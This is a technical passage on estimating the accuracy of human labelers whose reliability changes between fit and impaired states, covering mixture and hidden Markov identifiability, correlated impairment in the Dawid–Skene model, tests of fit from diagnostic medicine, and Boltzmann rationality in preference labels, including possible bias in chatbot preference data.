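Persistence changes this. Suppose that each of Carla's states lasts a whole day, and that the organiser has gold items for every day. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be Carla's two accuracies and $w$ the share of days on which she has the first. The probability that she gets $n$ gold items from the same day all right is

$$M_n=w\,p_1^n+(1-w)\,p_2^n.$$

With one item per day, the labels reveal only the average accuracy, $M_1$. With two, they also reveal $M_2$, but two numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns. The table compares Carla with two other labelers.

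| Labeler | One item right | Two of two right | Three of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% accurate | 70% | 49% | 34.3% |
| Carla: 90% on half the days, 50% on the rest | 70% | 53% | 42.7% |
| 80% on four fifths of the days, 30% on the rest | 70% | 53% | 41.5% |

Two items per day are enough to distinguish Carla from the steady labeler, but not from the third labeler. Assuming that nobody does worse than chance would rule out the third labeler. It would not rule out a labeler who is 95% accurate on 39% of days and 54% accurate on the rest, and who also matches Carla's figures for one and two items.

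With three items per day, the organiser can solve for all the unknowns:

$$p_1+p_2=\frac{M_3-M_1M_2}{M_2-M_1^2}=\frac{0.427-0.371}{0.53-0.49}=1.4,$$

$$p_1p_2=(p_1+p_2)M_1-M_2=0.98-0.53=0.45.$$

The only two numbers with a sum of 1.4 and a product of 0.45 are 0.9 and 0.5. Since her average accuracy is 0.7, Carla must work at each accuracy on half the days. The denominator in the first formula is the day-to-day variance of her accuracy, which is zero for a steady labeler.

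A labeler with $k$ states has $k$ accuracies and $k-1$ free shares, or $2k-1$ unknowns. The number of right answers among $n$ gold items follows a mixture of binomial distributions and provides $n$ free frequencies, so each spell must contain at least $2k-1$ gold items. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives this counting argument for binomial mixtures and cites a 1961 paper by Henry Teicher for the proof that $2k-1$ items are also enough.

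Other sources credit different papers. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) cites a 1963 paper by Teicher, whose abstract mentions results on binomial mixtures. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) cites a 1964 paper by Blischke. Blischke had already covered the case of two states in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions* (1962).

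Vandermeulen and Scott also prove that $2k-1$ observations per spell are enough however many answers are possible, and that for every $k$ there are cases where $2k-2$ are too few. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), three observations are enough for three states, instead of five, if no state's answer probabilities are a weighted sum of the other two's. This condition requires at least three possible answers, so it can't hold if the organiser records only whether each answer was right.

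### Spells with unknown boundaries

An organiser usually doesn't know when one spell ends and the next begins. A hidden Markov model can work without this information by assuming that the chance of switching states is the same at every step. If every item is a gold item, Carla's right and wrong answers form a hidden Markov model with two states and two possible observations. Allman and colleagues prove that the frequencies of patterns in three consecutive observations then determine both accuracies and both switching rates, but not which state is which. Like their condition for labelers, this result is generic, so it has exceptions.

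States that change at random between items are one such exception. For right and wrong answers, the covariance between neighbouring results shows how close a labeler is to an exception:

$$w(1-w)\,\lambda\,(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures persistence. It is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus one. If Carla has a 95% chance of staying in either state, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the covariance is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.036. She therefore gets both of two neighbouring items right 52.6% of the time, compared with 49% for a steady labeler.

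The covariance is zero if one state never occurs, if the current state doesn't affect the next one, or if the two accuracies are equal. According to Abraham and colleagues, these are the three cases in which a two-state hidden Markov model cannot be identified. Identifying the model takes far more labels when a labeler is close to any of these cases. Under Abraham and colleagues' bounds, halving the gap between the states can multiply the number of labels needed by 64.

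*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) gives conditions under which the model can be identified without exception. The states must produce different distributions of observations, the labeler must be able to reach every state from every other, and the chain must not move through the states in a fixed cycle. The matrix of switching probabilities must also have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With two states, this means that the current state affects the next one. Under these conditions, five consecutive observations are enough for two states if the chain starts with its long-run state probabilities. For a labeler who always starts the day fit, the theorem requires eleven consecutive observations from each of many days.

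Two of their examples show what goes wrong when a condition fails. Adapted to labeling, they are:

- **Impairment that varies between items.** Suppose that an impaired labeler is right 70% of the time on some items and 30% on others, and that chance decides which, separately for each item. The data are the same as for a single impaired state with an accuracy of 50%.
- **Two impairments with the same effect.** Suppose that tiredness and boredom lead to the same error rates, and that the labeler is equally likely to recover from either. The data are the same as for a single impaired state, so they contain no information about how often she goes from tired to bored.

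If the conditions hold, unlimited data also determine the number of states. That number is therefore hard to choose, as the previous section described, because data are limited and because people don't always behave as the model assumes.

### Another labeler in place of the gold items

Without gold items, the organiser can use Ben as a reference. He is right 80% of the time, a margin of 0.6. If Carla's accuracy is $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

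$$a=0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p.$$

The organiser can reverse this calculation to get Carla's accuracy from her agreement rate. Her 74% agreement rate when fit implies an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%, and her 50% rate when impaired implies an accuracy of (0.50 − 0.2)/0.6 = 50%.

She doesn't need to know in advance which items fall in which state. If Ben is steady, Carla's agreement with him can be treated like a correct answer on a gold item, except that the two "accuracies" are 74% and 50%. Carla agrees with him on 62% of single items, on both items in 39.9% of pairs from one spell, and on all three in 26.5% of triples. From these figures, the formulas above give a sum of 1.24 and a product of 0.37, so the two rates must be 74% and 50%.

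Agreement is a weaker signal than gold items, however. The labeler who is right 80% of the time on most days and 30% on the others agrees with Ben on 26.3% of triples, only 0.3 percentage points less often than Carla does. With gold items, the difference was 1.2 points.

The organiser can get Ben's margin from the three-labeler formula, which uses only average margins and therefore works even if Carla switches between states. A mistake in Ben's margin distorts the estimates for Carla. For example, if the organiser believes that Ben is right 90% of the time, she will estimate that Carla is right 80% of the time when fit.

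With only two labelers, she could use the Hui–Walter design described earlier. Hanada and Futami form its two groups by splitting the items on a classifier's score. Items from both groups can then be mixed throughout the day, which avoids the problem of one labeler being tired for the second batch.

Ben may have good and bad spells too. The organiser can allow for this by comparing Carla with a different person on each item. Take two consecutive items from one of Carla's spells, and compare her with Anna on the first and Ben on the second. The true labels cancel, as in the three-labeler formula, and the average of the product is

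$$\mathrm{E}\big[(x_{C1}x_{A1})(x_{C2}x_{B2})\big]=\mathrm{E}\big[m_C^2\big]\;\bar m_A\,\bar m_B.$$

Here $m_C$ is Carla's margin during the spell, and $\bar m_A$ and $\bar m_B$ are Anna's and Ben's average margins over all items. Anna's and Ben's states during the spell don't matter, because they are unrelated to each other and to Carla's. In the running example, the left side is 0.1536. Dividing by 0.8 × 0.6 gives 0.32, the average of Carla's squared margin. Her squared margin is 0.64 half the time and 0 otherwise. For a steady labeler with the same average accuracy, this average would be 0.16.

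Using a fourth person as the reference for a third item gives the average of Carla's cubed margin. The organiser then has three equations for Carla's two margins and the share of time she spends in each state. With the independence assumed here, labels from four people can identify Carla's states even if all four switch between states. Three people are enough if the organiser assumes that Carla guesses when impaired.

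### Theorems about several observers

Tune and colleagues study hidden Markov models in which several observers watch a single hidden chain, each with one fixed confusion matrix. In labeling, that chain could be the sequence of true labels or a state that all the labelers share. The model doesn't describe three labelers who each move between good and bad spells separately.

The result also has a mistake. Its condition is supposed to be necessary and sufficient for identifying any such model, but two states that change at random between observations satisfy it, and the averaging argument shows that they can't be identified. Tune and colleagues also claim that if one observer isn't enough, adding more observers with the same confusion matrix never helps. The Dawid–Skene model is a counterexample. One labeler's answers on a balanced task are distributed like fair coin tosses, but three equally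 accurate labelers satisfy Kruskal's condition for identifiability.

The theorem by Alexandrovich and colleagues can cover labelers with separate states if they all answer the same items in the same order. As in the previous section, the organiser treats three labelers' combined condition as one state with eight possible values. If each person's states persist, the switching matrix has full rank, as the theorem requires. But in the running example, impaired labelers guess, and the theorem does not apply because some of the eight combinations produce identical data. When Anna is fit and the other two are guessing, the three answers look like independent coin tosses, as they do when all three are guessing. If impaired labelers were right even 55% of the time, all eight combinations would differ, and the theorem would apply given 17 consecutive items. Using a different reference for each item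 works in either case.

Real labelers break several of the assumptions that these theorems share:

- **Constant switching rates.** People get tired as a session goes on, so the chance of becoming impaired probably rises. A later start to the data doesn't solve this, because the rates themselves keep changing.
- **Independent answers within a state.** The mice in the previous section tended to repeat or reverse earlier choices, and tired annotators gave longer runs of the same answer.
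- **Fixed error rates within a state.** Drugs changed the mice's behaviour within each state as well as how often each state occurred.
- **Independent labelers.** The Setswana annotators who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have talked to each other. People may also be impaired at the same time or struggle with the same hard items, which is the subject of the next section.

In practice, the reference method also requires other people to have labeled several of the items Carla labeled during a single spell. In a project that collects one label for most items and several for a few, short spells may contain no such items.

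### Which state is the impaired one?

The labels don't determine which state is which, even when they determine everything else. Abraham and colleagues note that swapping the two states' switching rates together with their answer probabilities leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For three labelers with two states each, there are eight ways to name the states. Swapping yes and no among the true labels doubles that to 16 descriptions of the same data.

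Label swapping hardly matters for a method that looks for the single best estimate, because it can report any of the 16. Allman and colleagues warn that swapping can cause major problems in Bayesian analyses, which average over many plausible estimates. If Carla's fit state is labeled "state 1" in half of those estimates and "state 2" in the other half, her accuracy averages 70% for both states.

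With gold items, the organiser can tell which state is the impaired one by checking which has more errors. Without them, she has to assume that it is the state with less agreement. In the running example, this is true if Ben does better than chance. If he were right only 20% of the time, the same agreement rates would mean that Carla is right 10% of the time in the first state and 50% in the second, so the state with less agreement would be the more accurate one.

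The assumption can also fail when everyone does better than chance, if the other labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose the other readers always miss a subtle fracture in 20 of every 100 X-rays and read the remaining 80 correctly. When Carla is rested, she finds 15 of the 20 fractures and reads the other 80 X-rays correctly, so she is right on 95 but agrees with the other readers on only 85. When she is tired, she misses all 20 fractures, so she is right on 80 and agrees with the others on all 100. An organiser who judged Carla by agreement would conclude that she was impaired when she was rested, and would discount the only labels that marked any of the subtle fractures.

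## What happens when several labelers are impaired together?

Suppose Carla and Dan label for the same company on the same shift. When the air conditioning breaks or a deadline keeps everyone late, both label less accurately. This shared impairment violates the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of conditional independence, because a mistake by Carla is a sign that Dan may be guessing too. The model then misestimates even their average accuracies.

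### Two people on the same shift

Suppose Dan, like Carla, is right 90% of the time when fit and 50% of the time when impaired. The two are always in the same state, and each state occurs half the time. Nora works elsewhere and has a 70% chance of being right on every item. All three have an average accuracy of 70%, or a margin of 0.4.

Nora's errors are unrelated to the others', so the average product of her label with either of theirs is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For Carla and Dan, the average has to be taken over their shared state:

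$$c_{CD}=0.5\times 0.8\times 0.8+0.5\times 0\times 0=0.32.$$

This is twice the figure for two unrelated labelers with the same accuracy. The three-labeler formula then gives

$$m_C=m_D=\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times 0.16}{0.16}}=0.57,\qquad m_N=\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.32}}=0.28,$$

or accuracies of 78%, 78% and 64%. Nora is the only one of the three who never has a useless spell, but she looks like the worst labeler.

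The mistake carries over to the true labels. The table gives the probability that the majority answer is right.

| Pattern | Items in 100 | According to the model | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 41 | 96% | 90% |
| Nora disagrees with the other two | 25 | 88% | 64% |
| Carla or Dan disagrees with the other two | 34 | 64% | 70% |

Carla and Dan outvote Nora on 25 items. The model predicts that they are wrong on 3 of these, but they are wrong on 9. Much of their agreement on the 25 items comes from guessing the same way.

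The organiser cannot detect the shared impairment from the labels, because three labelers with independent errors and constant accuracies of 78%, 78% and 64% would produce exactly the pattern frequencies in the table. More items would only make the organiser more certain of the wrong accuracies.

### A state that everyone shares

Something may also affect every labeler at once, such as a badly designed screen or a week of 12-hour shifts. Let $g$ be a factor that multiplies everyone's margin, so that labeler $j$ has a margin of $g\,m_j$. If the labelers' errors are otherwise independent, the average product of two labels is

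$$\mathrm{E}[x_jx_k]=\mathrm{E}[g^2]\,m_jm_k=\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[g^2]}\,m_j\Big)\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[g^2]}\,m_k\Big).$$

Labelers who never change, with margins of $\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[g^2]}\,m_j$, would give the same products. But the real average margins are $\mathrm{E}[g]\,m_j$, so the model overstates every margin by the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[g^2]}}{\mathrm{E}[g]}.$$

The ratio is 1 if $g$ is constant and greater than 1 otherwise. The model still ranks the labelers correctly, because it overrates them all by the same factor.

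If Nora joins the night shift and has the same two states as Carla and Dan, $g$ is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the ratio is 1.41. All three now appear 78% accurate. When they agree, the model gives their answer a 98% chance of being right, but the actual chance is 87%.

A milder shared state distorts the estimates much less. If $g$ alternates between 1 and 0.8, a labeler who is 90% accurate at best is 82% accurate at worst. The labeler's average accuracy is 86.0%, and the model's estimate is 86.2%. Most declines measured in real labelers are this size or smaller, so ordinary tiredness probably distorts estimated accuracies very little, even when all the labelers are tired at once.

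Hiring more people, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, fails in the severe case if the labelers are impaired together. If 21 labelers are each right 70% of the time independently, their majority is right on 97% of items. Suppose instead that they are all impaired whenever Carla is, which is on half the items. Their majority is then almost always right when they are fit and right half the time when they are impaired, so it is right on about 75% of items overall.

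With 21 labelers, the organiser can compare 210 pairs, and the constant-labeler model will fit every one of them. Three-way products don't help either, because they average zero when the classes are balanced and the errors symmetric. The first sign of trouble is in the four-way products:

$$\mathrm{E}[x_1x_2x_3x_4]=\mathrm{E}[g^4]\,m_1m_2m_3m_4.$$

The constant-labeler model replaces $\mathrm{E}[g^4]$ with $(\mathrm{E}[g^2])^2$. For four labelers who share Carla's state, the real average is 0.205 and the model predicts 0.102. With 400 items, the standard error of the average is about 0.05, so the gap is only about two standard errors. When $g$ alternates between 1 and 0.8, the gap reaches two standard errors at about 20,000 items, though there is also little harm to detect.

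### A bad hour or a hard item?

Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the labelers were impaired. If $g$ takes a new random value for each item, it could just as well be a property of the item. Perhaps half the X-rays are sharp, and the other half are so blurred that everyone guesses. Under either explanation, we average over $g$ in the same way to get the probability of an item's labels, so the two likelihoods are identical. GLAD, the model described earlier, gives each item an easiness that affects the labels much as $g$ does, although it enters through a curve instead of multiplying the margin directly.

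Medical statisticians use similar models for diagnostic tests. In *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis*, the probability that a test comes back positive is

$$\Pr(Y_i=1\mid\delta,t)=\Phi(a_{i\delta}+b_\delta t),$$

where $\delta$ is the patient's true condition, $t$ is a second hidden quantity that affects all the tests, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. The article says that $t$ may summarise attributes of the patient or of the tests. For X-rays, $t$ could be the quality of the image or the condition of everyone in the reading room.

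The explanation matters for what the organiser does next, although it doesn't change the probability that a particular answer is right. Labeling the items again after a night's sleep would fix errors made because the labelers were tired, but it wouldn't help if the X-ray was blurred.

Timing can help distinguish shared impairment from hard items. If the items are in random order, hard ones are scattered, while a spell of impairment affects consecutive items. Carla and Dan agree on 66% of items under either explanation. If they see the items in the same order, they agree on both items in a neighbouring pair 46% of the time with long spells of impairment and 44% of the time with scattered hard items. Repeating items on another day also helps, because a blurred X-ray will still be hard to read. So does assigning items to people and times at random.

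### Would a fourth labeler expose the problem?

Suppose Omar, who works alone and is always 70% accurate, labels the same items as Carla, Dan and the original, steady Nora. The organiser estimates Carla's accuracy at 78% by applying the formula to Carla, Dan and Nora, but at 70% by applying it to Carla, Nora and Omar. If all four labelers' errors were independent, the two estimates would be the same.

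Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, propose using this as a test. They conjecture that if all four trios give the same accuracies and the same share of yes items, the errors within any pair or trio are uncorrelated. The conjecture is false as stated. If four labelers all share Carla's state, every trio gives accuracies of 78% and a yes share of 50%, yet the errors are correlated.

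They also have a test that needs only three labelers. The share of yes items in a finite dataset is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if solving the independence equations gives a share containing an irreducible square root, the errors in that dataset can't be exactly uncorrelated. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues concede that the test has limited practical use, since real samples nearly always contain some small correlation. It would also miss the shared states above, because the equations then give a share of exactly one half.

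A fuller test compares the observed frequency of every answer pattern with the frequency the model predicts. Three labelers leave no spare frequencies for this test, as the earlier count of unknowns showed. For four labelers, Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, count 15 free frequencies and 9 unknowns, which leaves 6 frequencies for testing the model. They warn that a dataset can pass such tests even when the errors are not independent.

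The best evidence on how well these tests of fit work in practice comes from medicine, where the same model is used with diagnostic tests as the labelers and patients as the items. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three real examples. At the sample sizes usual in diagnostic studies, tests of fit often lacked the power to detect relevant dependence. When many answer patterns were rare, it helped to use a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial datasets from the fitted model and checks whether they fit as badly as the real one.

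Detecting that something is wrong is also easier than finding out what. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets, each with four medical tests and 500 to 5,000 patients. Tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors among sick patients, and all other errors were independent. They then fitted a model that assumed all errors were independent and checked for misfit with three standard tools.

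| Tool | Found misfit overall | Blamed tests 1 and 2 | Blamed tests 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 74.3% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| $G^2$ statistic | 64.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| $\chi^2$ statistic | 67.5% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

All three tools flagged the innocent pair far more often than the guilty one. The four labelers show how this can happen. The model can fit the frequent agreement between Carla and Dan by giving them margins of 0.57 and Nora and Omar margins of 0.28. This matches five of the six pairs, but it predicts an average product of 0.08 for Nora and Omar, when the actual value is 0.16. If the model instead gives everyone the correct margin of 0.4, it matches every pair except Carla and Dan, for whom it predicts 0.16 when the actual value is 0.32. The first version leaves a smaller gap, so the fitted model will be closer to it, and the organiser will suspect Nora and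 Omar of copying from each other.

In the simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the tools worked better when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. The model typically overestimated the share of sick patients that the two dependent tests detected. The median error was 9 percentage points, and in some cases it was about 40.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

An organiser who detects dependence could add it to the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to do this, which are to add a term for each dependent pair or to give each patient a hidden quantity like $t$ above. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, warned that models with different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well and still give different error rates.

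For example, four labelers who share Carla's state are right 90% of the time on half the items and guess on the rest, for an average accuracy of 70%. Another four are always right on 18% of items and right 71% of the time on the others, for an average of 76%. Any given pattern of answers is equally likely from either group, so no number of items would tell them apart. Any average between 70% and 76% is compatible with the same data, even if the organiser assumes that the four labelers are equally good and never worse than chance. With six labelers in each group, the organiser could tell the two groups apart.

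The problem also comes up with real diagnostic tests. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard*, studied tests for Campylobacter and cautioned that different assumptions about dependence can lead to inconsistent estimates of accuracy. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, used rapid tests for leptospirosis in Tanzania to study what happens when a model allows for two hidden states but there are more. The extra states substantially biased the estimated accuracies, and tests of fit could not routinely detect them. A shared impairment adds hidden states in the same way, since an item can be a yes or a no, and the labelers can be impaired or unimpaired when they see it.

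### Using records of the shared cause

If a maintenance log shows when the air conditioning was broken, the organiser can analyse the good and bad shifts separately. Within the good shifts, Carla and Dan no longer change together, and the three-labeler formula correctly gives 90%, 90% and 70%.

Egami and Shin develop this idea into a general method. They require the labelers' errors to be independent only after accounting for the true label and recorded variables. These variables can include features of the item, such as the length of a text, and circumstances of the labeling, such as its order, its duration or "recorded fatigue". They can also include an estimate of difficulty based on disagreement among additional labelers. Such an estimate might also pick up some shared lapses, since a hard item and a shared lapse look alike in the labels.

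The method works only if every labeler's answers depend on the truth under every recorded condition. Carla and Dan guess on the bad shifts, so all three average products are zero there, and the three-labeler formula fails. The organiser can conclude that at most one of the three was doing better than guessing. She can't tell which one unless she assumes that Nora's accuracy is the same on every shift.

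An inaccurate log is a more common problem. Suppose the log is right about Carla and Dan's shared state only 80% of the time. Carla's estimated accuracy is then 86% on shifts marked as good, when it should be 82%, and 68% on shifts marked as bad, when it should be 58%. Her overall estimate is 77%, hardly better than the 78% from ignoring the log. A record of who worked late, or a tiredness rating people fill in at the end of the day, could easily be this inaccurate.

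Alternatively, the organiser can group people who might share a state. Egami and Shin's method allows any dependence within a group, as long as at least three groups make errors independently of each other. If Carla and Dan form one group, Nora the second and Omar the third, the organiser would treat Carla and Dan's two answers as a single answer with four possible values. She could then learn that both are right on 53% of items, both are wrong on 13%, and they split on 34%, which gives the correct accuracy of 70% for each. She needs to know who shares a state with whom, but not when they were impaired. The method fails if a state affects all three groups, so the organiser would be sensible to choose labelers who work in different places and at different hours.

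Egami and Shin tested their method with language models as the labelers, estimating how an accusation of official wrongdoing affects whether an online complaint in China gets reported to higher authorities. Experts had labeled all 1,412 complaints, which gave the researchers a correct answer to compare against. Across 500 resamples of the data, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained that answer 86% of the time, compared with between 15% and 57% when the researchers treated one language model's labels as the truth. In a separate simulation where the labelers' errors were independent, the method's intervals contained the correct answer 95% of the time, as they should.

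The method is clearly better than ignoring errors, but on the real complaints its intervals missed nearly three times as often as they should have. Shared errors among the three language models may be part of the reason. Neither test involved people whose condition changed, so there is no evidence yet on how well the method would work with recorded fatigue as one of its variables.

### Could shared working conditions bias preference data?

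Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the people who compare chatbot replies may also be impaired together. AI companies often hire them through a few vendors, so large groups may work in the same region, on similar schedules and under the same rules. Some may also moderate content and carry the strain of distressing material over into comparing replies. Others may be distressed by descriptions of abuse or suicide in the conversations they are judging.

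Their argument keeps the direction of the shift separate from the correlation between raters. A shift in one direction biases the average, as in their example in the first section, whether or not the raters are strained at the same time. Correlation makes the average less precise. For groups of $n$ raters with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the number of raters has to be divided by

$$1+(n-1)\rho.$$

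With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the average is only as precise as one from 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among such raters.

Correlation does more harm in the Dawid–Skene model than in a simple average. The model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so correlation raised Carla and Dan's estimated accuracy from 70% to 78% even with no shift in either direction. A company that averages preferences avoids that mistake, but its average would still move if many raters shifted the same way.

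Training could then enlarge the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider two replies that raters would normally choose equally often, and suppose strain raises one reply's share to 53%. A reward model trained to score replies from these choices would score that reply higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from its original behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the favoured reply increase by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, they more than triple. Checking the reward model against further choices by the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because those choices would contain the same shift.

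All of this is a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and it is rarely public how many of them also compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say some findings would count against their idea, such as preferences that stay stable over time after controlling for topic, chatbot version and instructions. Drift within sessions would support it, as would several raters changing at once after a surge of disturbing prompts. A simultaneous change after new instructions would be much weaker evidence, since new instructions are supposed to change everyone's answers.

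Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available language model, and measure features such as how early and how often each reply validates the user's feelings. The pilot wouldn't examine raters. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used in one stage of Tulu's training, so human tiredness can't directly explain what that stage added. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of their measurements and say that it cannot show whether raters' states caused any difference. To test that, they suggest controlled experiments comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because the material could retraumatize participants.

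## How is impairment expressed when the label is a preference?

Preferences often have no true label, so models of them start from values, which are numbers that represent how good the labeler considers each option. These models usually represent impairment as a lower rationality coefficient, β, which makes the labeler's choices noisier but leaves her values the same.

### From values to choices

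Suppose a labeler gives options A and B the values $v_A$ and $v_B$. In the Boltzmann model, which economists know as the logit model, the probability that she picks A is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\beta v_A}}{e^{\beta v_A}+e^{\beta v_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

The log-odds (natural logarithm of the odds) of picking A are therefore β times the gap between the two values. If β is 0, she is equally likely to pick either option. If β is very large, she almost always picks the option she values more. The table shows how often she does so with a β of 2 when she is fit and 0.5 when she is impaired.

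| Gap in value | Fit (β = 2) | Impaired (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |

Unlike in the Dawid–Skene model, the size of the gap in quality between the two replies matters. Even a fit labeler is close to guessing when the replies are about equally good, and an impaired one still usually avoids a terrible reply. Very close pairs are therefore little help in telling whether a labeler is impaired. The impaired labeler in the running example would have a β of 0.

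*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier research often gave β one fixed value for all kinds of feedback or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

### The labeler's condition or her situation

The "state" in "state-dependent rationality" can mean two things. In the models of fit and impaired labelers, it is a condition of the person. In reinforcement learning, it is the situation in which someone acts, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. A chess player's β depends on the situation if she blunders in endgames, and on her condition if she blunders after midnight.

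Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, uses "state" in the reinforcement-learning sense, to mean the situation a person is in. He acknowledges that some cases require modeling a person's changing attention, knowledge and mood, but starts with situations because he considers them more promising and practical. His method would learn which situations people make mistakes in, so it would detect tiredness only if tired people tended to end up in particular situations.

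### What choices reveal about β

Suppose Carla picks reply A over reply B 88% of the time when fit and 62% of the time when impaired. Her log-odds, which equal β times the gap in value between the replies, are about 2 and 0.5. If the gap is 1, her β is 2 when fit and 0.5 when impaired. If the gap is 4, her β is 0.5 when fit and 0.125 when impaired. Multiplying β by any positive number and dividing all the values by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so β itself cannot be determined from choices alone, however many there are.

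The ratio is 4 in both cases. If Carla's values are the same in both states and the organiser knows which state she was in for each choice, the unknown gap cancels, so the ratio is identifiable. Adding more options provides a check, because the log-odds for every pair should shrink by the same factor.

| Pair | Log-odds when fit | Choice when fit | Log-odds when impaired | Choice when impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
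| A over B | 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 56% |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 0.75 | 68% |

If Carla instead picked B over C only 40% of the time when impaired, a lower β couldn't explain it, and her values may have changed too.

Estimating the ratio takes a lot of data because the impaired log-odds are close to zero. With 100 choices between A and B in each state, the 95% range for the impaired log-odds is roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Even if the organiser knew the fit log-odds exactly, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 20.

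The values have another ambiguity that is easy to confuse with this one. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, because only the gaps between them matter. *Preselection Bandits* (2019) describes this problem for scores that correspond to the exponentials of the values. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect, so the paper sets the largest score to 1. This sets the largest value to 0 but doesn't fix the scale, so values of 0, −1 and −3 with a β of 2 still give the same choices as values of 0, −2 and −6 with a β of 1.

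### If nobody recorded the state

The cancellation above requires a record of Carla's state. If her state changes at random from one choice to the next and nobody records it, her choices may still reveal this, which was impossible with class labels. For a steady labeler, the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds of choosing A over C. Suppose the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, and Carla has a β of 2 on half her choices and guesses on the rest. She then picks A over B 69% of the time, and B over C equally often. A steady labeler with those rates would pick A over C 83% of the time, but Carla does so only 74% of the time because she sometimes guesses even on easy pairs.

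This inference depends entirely on the formula for choice probabilities. A labeler who never changes, but whose reliability levels off at 75% however large the gap between the options, would make the same choices. The organiser would need to be confident that a steady person's choices follow the Boltzmann curve, which is hard to check without a person known to be steady.

The problem gets worse if each state can have its own values. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Zhao and Xia that mixtures of this general kind are not identifiable from pairwise choices.

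Long spells help, as they do for class labels, because choices from the same spell share a β. Other labelers help less. Ben's answers could stand in for gold items when he and Carla were both trying to match the truth, but two people stating preferences may disagree because they like different things.

### Letting β vary with the comparison

A labeler's β can also depend on what she is comparing. A programmer might judge code reliably but nearly guess about poetry. If β can take any value for every pair, her choices show which option she prefers but not by how much. When she picks one option 88% of the time, the organiser can't tell whether she strongly prefers it or finds the two easy to compare. A useful model therefore has to restrict how β varies.

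Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give each teacher a speciality, with β highest for comparisons near it. They simulated four such teachers and used their choices to train programs on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated body walk. Picking teachers at random gave average final scores of 396 for the pole and 259 for walking. Sending each comparison to the teacher with the highest β raised these to 756 and 890. Each method had only five runs and the results were very uneven, so the improvement for the pole could be chance, but the improvement for walking is clear.

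The experiment gave the selection rule each teacher's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be possible with real people. It therefore shows how much knowing β might help, but not how to learn it. They also note that some comparisons fall outside every teacher's speciality, so every teacher judges them poorly. An impairment shared by every labeler would cause a similar problem, because switching labelers wouldn't help.

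### When reward and rationality trade places

Lerner restricts β by describing each situation with a list of features, $\phi(s)$. Both β and the cost of being in the situation are weighted sums of these features, with weights $\theta_\beta$ and $\theta_R$. The probability of a course of action $\xi$ is then

$$P(\xi)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{s\in\xi}\big(\theta_\beta\cdot\phi(s)\big)\big(\theta_R\cdot\phi(s)\big)\Big).$$

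Swapping the two sets of weights doesn't change this formula. For example, the two features might be walking distance and crowding for a cook in a busy kitchen. She might want to avoid walking and choose more reliably where it's crowded, or want to avoid crowds and choose more reliably where distances are longer. Either way, each term in the sum is distance times crowding, so her behaviour can't show which of the two she minds. Lerner therefore describes the parameters as redundant when the data come from one person.

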